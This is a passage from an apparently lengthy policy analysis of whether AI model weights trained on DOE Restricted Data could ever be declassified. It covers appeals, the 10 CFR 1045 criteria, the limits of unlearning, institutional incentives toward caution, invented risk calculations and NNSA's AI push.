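If DOE withholds Restricted Data after a mandatory review, the requester can appeal within 60 days to the Director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security (EHSS), whose decision is final within the executive branch. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the requester has 90 days to appeal to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, although the EHSS director still decides whether to release any Restricted Data. An interagency panel hears appeals about National Security Information but has no authority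 over Restricted Data. When an item contains both, DOE must delete the Restricted Data before the panel sees the rest. Nobody can reliably delete Restricted Data from a model, so the panel would probably never see the weights.

Employees with access to Restricted Data have a better route. DOE says it expects them to challenge classifications they believe are wrong, and it forbids retaliation against those who do. An agency must give an initial response within 60 days. If it hasn't responded within 180, the employee can appeal to the Office of Classification and then to the EHSS director. A challenge can concern a particular piece of matter, so an engineer could challenge the marking of a model marked Secret only because someone stored it on a classified network. The training record would then be strong evidence.

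### Declassifying the facts instead

The other route is to leave the weights unchanged and determine whether the facts in them still need protection. The EHSS director makes this decision and must judge whether publication would pose an undue risk to the common defense and security. Anyone may submit a written proposal that describes the information. DOE also reviews its guides at least once every five years and declassifies any information that no longer meets the standard.

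Section 1045.70 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists seven criteria:

| Question about the information | A "yes" favours |
|---|---|
| Is it so widely known, or so apparent to experts, that classifying it would damage the system's credibility? | Release |
| Would publication help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise jeopardize a US weapon? | Secrecy |
| Would it significantly help adversaries to acquire or improve nuclear weapons? | Secrecy |
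| Would it help terrorists? | Secrecy |
| Would publication harm foreign relations? | Secrecy |
| Would it benefit public welfare, including education and economic growth? | Release |
| Would it make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public? | Release |

The regulation has no formula for weighing these seven factors against one another. All of them concern the information, so the model's usefulness matters little. A model that writes excellent engineering reports might be very valuable to industry, but that would not justify publishing the failure temperature of valve 417.

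Of the criteria, progress in AI is most likely to affect the first. If several public models could work out a classified value from open literature, officials would find it harder to argue that secrecy still protected anything. They could consider such evidence in a classified proposal without publicly confirming the value. But a model's ability to produce a value is weaker evidence than publication in a textbook, because a user may not be able to tell the right answer from plausible wrong ones.

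Section 1045.70 also has a rule that seems to favour release. If there is "significant doubt about the need to classify the information", the Director of the Office of Classification cannot classify it. This rule applies to initial decisions about new information, such as a statement that a model has put together for the first time. When DOE considers declassifying existing Restricted Data, the EHSS director must use the same criteria under section 1045.100, but that section does not mention the rule about doubt.

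Even if the rule did apply to old information, it would not resolve doubts about an unlearned model, because it concerns only whether information is secret. An official may be certain that a dimension is secret but very unsure whether the weights still hold it, and nothing in Part 1045 gives the laboratory the benefit of the doubt in that case.

DOE starts from the presumptions in section 1045.80. It presumes that information is Restricted Data if it concerns weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of US weapons, their deployments and specific yields, or the special features of naval reactors. It presumes that information is not Restricted Data if it concerns magnetic confinement fusion, the date and location of US nuclear tests, or the types of waste from weapons production. A laboratory that wanted a publishable model could reasonably train one on documents about this second group of subjects.

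DOE presumes that the properties of uranium and plutonium are unclassified at standard temperature and pressure, but not under the conditions of a nuclear explosion. For the wide range of conditions in between, officials have to consult the guides. This works better for documents than for models, because a reviewer can check each measurement in a report against the guides, but a model could give values for conditions that no guide anticipated.

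The Defense Department shares the decision on Formerly Restricted Data and on any Restricted Data that relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons. DOE could declassify facts about weapon design or the production of nuclear materials on its own, but it would need the Defense Department's agreement to declassify any deployment plans in the archive.

This route gets harder quickly as the number of subjects grows. Suppose the archive covers 100 topics and DOE would agree to declassify each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that it would clear all of them is

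0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

The laboratory could combine the two routes by asking DOE to declassify the 95 or so harmless topics and trying to remove only the rest. The forget set would then be smaller, and the laboratory would have fewer facts to test for. But the remaining topics would be the most sensitive ones, and the evidence that they had been removed would have the same weaknesses.

### Current policy on AI

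The most direct federal guidance on AI and classified information is *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (March 30, 2026), issued by the Information Security Oversight Office. This office, part of the National Archives, oversees classification under the executive order. The notice prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information.

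The notice describes "open" AI systems as ones that may update their "internal parameters" in response to new information, and "closed" systems as ones that stay fixed unless developers change them. These terms don't refer to whether the weights are public, so a downloadable model that never updates would count as closed. The notice does not address whether parameters become classified when a system learns from classified input, or how they could later become unclassified. It is also based on the executive order, not the Atomic Energy Act, so even a clear answer would not have settled the status of weights trained on Restricted Data.

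Order 452.8A doesn't mention AI or trained models either, although DOE approved it after NNSA had opened a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data. Its definition of matter includes electronic and digital forms, which would cover weights. The closest precedent in the order is Sigma 18, a category it abolishes, which included complete weapon designs and weapon design codes, the programs that simulate how weapons work. DOE has therefore long accepted that software can be weapon data. But unlike weights, a simulation code contains equations and data that programmers wrote and a reviewer can read.

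The Department of Energy's general policy on generative AI, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines it as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data". This definition reasonably summarizes why training on secrets is a problem, but it is part of a policy on use and doesn't classify anything.

DOE appears to have no public classification bulletin on model weights, but this is weak evidence about what it has decided internally. Many classification guides are themselves classified, and section 1045.45 requires agencies to limit even the unclassified ones to people who need them. NNSA or the laboratories may also have local instructions. If they have already trained a model on Restricted Data, someone must at least have decided how to mark it.

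### Would the rules expire?

In May 2026 DOE proposed an expiry date for Part 1045. President Trump had ordered several agencies in April 2025 to add "sunset" provisions to their energy regulations, so that each rule would lapse unless the agency renewed it. The Department of Energy (2026) published the change as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes that an agency expects to be uncontroversial. The rule covered 28 parts of the department's regulations and was due to take effect on July 13. Most parts would have expired after one year, but the rule gave Part 1045 and six others five years, until July 13, 2031, because they affect DOE's ability to protect people, facilities, materials and information.

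The rule never took effect because DOE withdrew it on July 9 after receiving adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), remained pending, and DOE had announced no timetable for it. A group of state attorneys general objected in the California Attorney General's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that DOE had not adequately explained the basis for the change. No final rule seems to have followed by October 2026, so Part 1045 currently has no expiry date.

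If DOE adopts the proposal, the 2031 expiration date will probably move to five years after the new rule takes effect. The Secretary could extend the date repeatedly, by up to five years each time. Amending a regulation would not postpone its expiration, so if DOE added a section on model weights to Part 1045, the new section would expire with the rest unless the Secretary extended the date.

The regulation's expiry would not declassify anything. The Atomic Energy Act would still define Restricted Data, and section 142 would still govern how information leaves that category, including the Defense Department's part in creating Formerly Restricted Data. The regulation's presumptions, 30-day and 90-day limits, rule about significant doubt and procedure for challenges would lapse unless DOE kept them in internal orders. Its definition of declassification for matter would lapse too. A laboratory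 with an unlearned model would probably be worse off without that definition, which it would otherwise rely on to argue that the model no longer contains or reveals secrets.

### What a guide topic for weights would have to specify

The Director of the Office of Classification approves DOE's classification guidance and, for information in NNSA's area, needs the agreement of NNSA's own classification officer, according to a 2016 archive copy of the Department of Energy's *Office of Classification* page. Both would probably have to accept any rule on weights from the weapons laboratories. Here is an invented example of what they might write:

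| Item | Status in this example |
|---|---|
| Weights trained only on reviewed unclassified material, with a complete training record | Unclassified, after a check for compilation |
| Weights trained on Restricted Data | Highest level and category in the training data |
| Checkpoints, gradients and removable add-on weights from the same training | Same as the trained weights |
| Copies after unlearning, distillation, merging or compression | Same as the original, unless the director approves a lower status |
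| Forget sets, test questions and test answers | Same as the information they contain or reveal |
| List of subjects removed from a model | Decided case by case |

A derivative classifier could apply most of this table using the training record, without running the model. This is a large practical advantage because these classifiers know about weapons but may know very little about neural networks. The table would also determine how to handle by-products an engineer might not think of as secret, such as the updates that laboratories exchange in federated learning.

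The fourth row is the difficult one. DOE could leave out the exception, so that weights trained on Restricted Data would stay classified whatever anyone did to them afterward. That rule would be simple to apply, but it would mean that unlearning could never lead to release. DOE would probably choose this version today, because retraining has often brought back knowledge that seemed to be gone.

If DOE kept the exception, the guide would have to define "reveals" for a file that people can alter. The definition would need to specify the adversary's access, money and time, as would any certificate that a model lacks specific knowledge. It would also have to state whether narrowing a classified value to two candidates counts as revealing it.

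The guide would also have to state which tests are acceptable, who may run them, and how many attacks must fail before DOE can release the weights. DOE could tighten these requirements at the guide's next five-year review, but that would be too late for any weights it had already released. And if DOE handled this guide like its others, outside researchers might never see the thresholds, so they could not tell DOE when a new attack had made those thresholds obsolete.

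## Incentives and risk tolerance of the deciding institutions

Under DOE's rules, a few officials judge how much remaining risk in a set of weights is acceptable. They would gain very little from releasing a useful model and would take much of the blame if someone later extracted a weapon secret from it.

### Who gains and who takes the blame

The table returns to the weapons laboratory that asks DOE for permission to publish a fine-tuned model after unlearning.

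| | Gain if the release goes well | Cost if a secret gets out |
|---|---|---|
| DOE reviewer | Almost none | Responsibility for the decision, possible sanctions |
| Office of Classification | Some credit for a credible system | Questions from Congress, stricter rules |
| NNSA | Easier work with companies and universities | Help to adversaries, less trust in its use of AI |
| Weapons laboratory | Publications, recruits and partners | Civil penalties, lower contract fees |
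| Department of Defense | Little | Weaknesses exposed in weapons it relies on |
| Developer of the base model | Publicity and an improved version of its product | Bad publicity |
| Outside researchers | A new model to use and study | No official blame |

Within the government, the laboratory has the most to gain from a release, but it can't approve one. NNSA can already run the classified version on its own computers, so a declassified version would help it only when it works with people who lack clearances. Outside researchers would benefit at almost no risk to their careers, but they have no say in the decision. They would also be most likely to discover that the weights reveal classified information, which gives the laboratory another reason not to share the weights with them.

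The developer's interest depends on how it earns money. A company that already gives its weights away loses nothing when someone publishes an improved copy, but one that sells access to a closed model would be giving away its main product. It would probably refuse before DOE had anything to review. The model used to help design the Aires Tide test vehicle was closed, since Williams described it in War on the Rocks as a frontier commercial model that the laboratories use under licence.

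### Penalties for mistakes in either direction

Under section 1045.25 of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who misclassifies information by knowingly, willfully or negligently breaking the classification rules is subject to sanctions. These range from a reprimand, suspension or dismissal to civil or criminal penalties. The wording is firmer than in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), under which such an action "may result in" sanctions.

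Misclassification includes both marking a harmless report Secret and releasing a secret one, so on paper the rule treats the two errors alike. But a wrongly released secret may end up in the newspapers, while few people see a wrongly withheld report. To correct for this, Section 1045.45 requires agencies to check a sample of their classification decisions for accuracy. This works for reports because a second classifier can read them. But a second classifier who suspected that a model had been safe to release would need the same proof of safety that the first classifier lacked.

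A reviewer who misses a classified paragraph in a document can at least show that they followed the classification guide. There is no accepted procedure for reviewing model weights, so after a leak the reviewer could look negligent for having skipped almost any attack.

The contractors that run the weapons laboratories have money at stake. According to a notice from the Department of Energy (2005), the Atomic Energy Act allowed penalties of up to $100,000 per violation and required DOE's contracts to reduce the contractor's fee when the contractor or an employee broke the rules for protecting Restricted Data. The *Civil penalties* provision of the Code of Federal Regulations (Section 824.4) applies to violations of Part 1045 as well as the separate rules on safeguarding. If a laboratory published a model that revealed Restricted Data, it might have to argue about whether it had committed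 one violation or thousands.

Section 1045.75 bars officials from classifying information, keeping it classified or blocking its declassification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. A laboratory whose attempt at unlearning failed badly couldn't classify the result merely because it was embarrassing. DOE also couldn't keep a model secret to shield one AI company from its rivals.

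The ban would rarely force the release of a model that has undergone unlearning, because the facts at issue are secret and there is real doubt about whether the weights still contain them. An official could refuse on those grounds alone, and nobody could show that career concerns had decided the outcome.

### What studies of overclassification found

In 1995 the Department of Energy (DOE) asked a group chaired by Albert Narath to re-examine everything the department kept secret. The *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) concluded that the "born classified" rule creates an environment "fostering overclassification". DOE had also generally classified whole documents at the level of their most sensitive part, without marking which part that was. Classifying model weights would return DOE to this practice, because the whole file would be classified at the level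 of the most sensitive data used to train it.

The group also wrote of "timidity in the declassification process", and blamed it partly on the law. The group understood the Act to give DOE no authority to reclassify Restricted Data once it had been declassified, so an official could not correct a mistaken release. It recommended that Congress grant that power. The power would hardly matter for weights, because nobody could recall the published copies.

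Studies of the wider government found similar incentives. The Moynihan Commission, which Congress created to examine official secrecy, argued in 1997 that secrecy is a form of regulation whose burdens the public can't see. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President, recommended "safe harbor" protection for officials who follow good risk-management practice and decide in good faith to classify information at a lower level or not at all. Such protection makes sense only if officials expect more trouble for classifying too little than too much. Both bodies dealt mainly with information classified under executive orders, so their findings are weaker evidence about weapon designs, where caution is easier to justify.

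A safe harbour for weights might protect a reviewer who correctly carried out an approved set of tests. This would make an honest decision easier, but it would not improve the tests. If the approved tests were weak, it would remove the reviewer's main personal reason to ask for stronger ones.

In its 2026 rule on expiry dates for regulations, the Department of Energy wrote that merely promising to review rules "fails to provide the agency with an adequate incentive" to do so. The five-yearly reviews of classification guides have the same weakness, because reviewers lose nothing by leaving everything secret.

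### A release decision in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits worth $50 million, and that if its weights gave away an important weapon secret, the loss would be $50 billion. If p is the probability of that loss, release pays only if

$50 million > p × $50 billion

which means that p must be below 0.1 per cent, or one in 1,000.

This comparison leaves out the option of waiting. DOE can release the model later, but it can't take the model back once it is released. Suppose that waiting a year would cost $5 million in lost benefits, and that new attacks published during the year would expose half of the models that hold a dangerous secret. Waiting would then avoid an expected loss of p × 0.5 × $50 billion, which exceeds $5 million whenever p is above 0.02 per cent. The same argument might apply again each year until new attacks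 stopped exposing secrets or further delay became expensive.

Blame lowers the threshold again. Suppose the deciding office feels 1 per cent of the benefit, as credit, and 10 per cent of the loss, as investigations and damaged careers. Its own threshold, leaving aside the option to wait, is

$500,000 / $5 billion = 0.01 per cent

No laboratory could measure probabilities this small from experience. By the formula used earlier for random questions, a laboratory would need about 3/p comparable releases without a leak to rule out a leak rate above p with 95 per cent confidence.

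| What the office takes into account | Release now if p is below | Clean releases needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| Full benefit and full loss | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| The same, with the option to wait | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Its own credit and blame | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Its own credit and blame, with the option to wait | 0.002% | 150,000 |

DOE has no public record of releasing such a model, so an official would have to rely on judgement. Extra caution is sound policy when the reason is that a release cannot be undone, since the whole country bears the loss, but not when the reason is fear of blame. If DOE would learn nothing by waiting, a model with a 0.05 per cent chance of leaking would be worth releasing on these figures, but the office would refuse to release it.

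All of this depends heavily on the assumed loss. If the loss were $500 million instead of $50 billion, the basic threshold would rise to 10 per cent. For a model trained on a mixed archive, the loss estimate has to reflect the most damaging fact the weights might hold, even if most of the archive is harmless.

### Secrets that DOE has released

DOE has declassified information despite these incentives. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an openness initiative and disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of all American nuclear tests secret. She also released figures on plutonium production and mercury use in weapons production, and key information about fusion energy. Much of the fusion information was about inertial confinement, in which lasers or other drivers compress a small pellet of fuel. The department then held 28 public meetings, and more than 1,000 people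 responded.

The initiative came from senior leadership, and President Clinton publicly praised it. A Secretary who orders a release takes responsibility away from the staff who carry it out. This suggests that the first declassification of a model, if one ever happens, would need an order from a senior official who wanted it.

Narath's review was part of the same initiative. Seven working groups examined more than 50 headquarters classification guides, which supported about 800 local ones. The Department of Energy report recommended declassifying 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. Public commenters had asked for "high fences" around the most sensitive subjects and the release of much of the rest. The report's central principle was that classification must rest only on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security."

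A laboratory could use that principle to argue for release, since an official who can't name any fact that a model still reveals has arguably not identified a risk. But the group also wrote that "there is no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design", and it advised officials to err on the side of protection when judging what would help a country or terrorist group seeking a weapon. It would also be hard to strictly protect one group of topics inside a model trained on both.

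The size of the nuclear stockpile is probably the best-known recent case. Before 2010, the government had declassified the totals only for 1945 to 1961, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), a research group that has long pressed for their release. The table lists some later disclosures.

| Date of the total | Warheads | Administration that released it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,113 | Obama |
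| September 2015 | 4,571 | Obama |
| September 2017 | 3,822 | Trump |
| September 2020 | 3,750 | Biden |
| September 2023 | 3,748 | Biden |

The earliest figure comes from Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, and the last three come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The 2015 total embarrassed the administration that released it because it showed that President Obama had reduced the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified*. In that case, at least, officials behaved as section 1045.75 requires.

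The 2020 stockpile total shows how much disclosure can depend on who is in office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* reported that a Defense Department working group had refused to release it. The next administration published it in 2021. Officials then denied requests for later totals, most recently in February 2024, but released them later that year. No newer official total seems to have appeared by October 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate the current stockpile at about 3,700 warheads.

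A stockpile total reflects human decisions, and the 1997 review considered such information fully protectable if the government controls it strictly. Yet the Federation of American Scientists had estimated 3,708 warheads for September 2023, only 40 fewer than the official count, according to its *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. Publishing the official count therefore gave adversaries very little new information. Officials also knew they were releasing a single number, so they couldn't reveal anything else by accident. The openness initiative and the stockpile disclosures show that DOE will accept some risk when it can identify the fact it is releasing. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would publish model weights, whose contents it can't list.

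### The Genesis Mission and the pressure for speed

NNSA's leaders are under pressure to move faster with AI, and their public statements help show whether that pressure favours releasing models. FedScoop reported that Williams told an Amazon conference in June 2026 that while others at DOE bring companies into the Genesis Mission, his work is "to run the dark side of that". He compared AI to a river in which industry travels where the current is fastest, while organizations that build their own silos drift toward the bank and finish their projects after industry has moved on. He said, "We can no longer have a five- to seven-year procurement cycle".

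In September he wrote in War on the Rocks that his top responsibility is to speed up the modernization of the stockpile and its supporting facilities. He denied that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China but described "a capabilities race", and he wants new weapons soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. He also reassured readers that once the laboratories load a commercial model onto their isolated classified computers, only the US government can access its outputs.

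These remarks do not call for moving trained weights out of the classified system. Williams wants commercial models brought in quickly, and NNSA's new cloud for Secret/Restricted Data serves that purpose. Reviewing weights for release would take time from cleared weapons experts whom the modernization programme also needs. The review would also be slow, and the base model might be well behind current models by the time it finished. Officials who believe they are in a race have an additional reason not to release weights that could help the other side.

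The pressure could favour release if classification kept NNSA from working with companies and universities whose staff lack clearances. Williams's complaint about silos could support that argument. But the Genesis Mission already has another solution in Genesis-Science-1, the open model that DOE announced with Arcee AI, which is to be trained on material that has already passed release review. With public models built from reviewed data and commercial models running on classified computers, there is little demand for a model that starts out classified and is later released.

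### The cheaper choice

A laboratory can keep its fine-tuned model on the classified network and use an unclassified model everywhere else, either the original base model or a version fine-tuned on reviewed material. A checkpoint from before the classified training would serve much the same purpose.

If the laboratory keeps its weapons-trained model classified, it has to maintain two models, and staff who move between networks have to work with a weaker one on the unclassified side. Outside partners get none of the improvement from classified training. But releasing a copy with the weapons data unlearned would save little money, because the laboratory would still want the full model for weapons work and would still have to protect it.

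The existence of an unclassified alternative also shrinks the benefit of release. In the invented example, suppose that an unclassified model would provide $45 million of the $50 million in benefits. Publishing the unlearned model would then add only $5 million. If testing and review cost $2 million, the net gain would be $3 million, and the threshold would fall to

$3 million / $50 billion = 0.006 per cent

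even before the office considered waiting or blame.

The result would be different for a model that had learned only minor secrets. If the worst fact in its training data were an old deployment figure whose exposure would cost $100 million, the same $3 million gain would justify a risk of exposure of up to 3 per cent. But DOE and the Defense Department might well be willing to declassify a fact like that, and then nobody would have to remove it from the weights.
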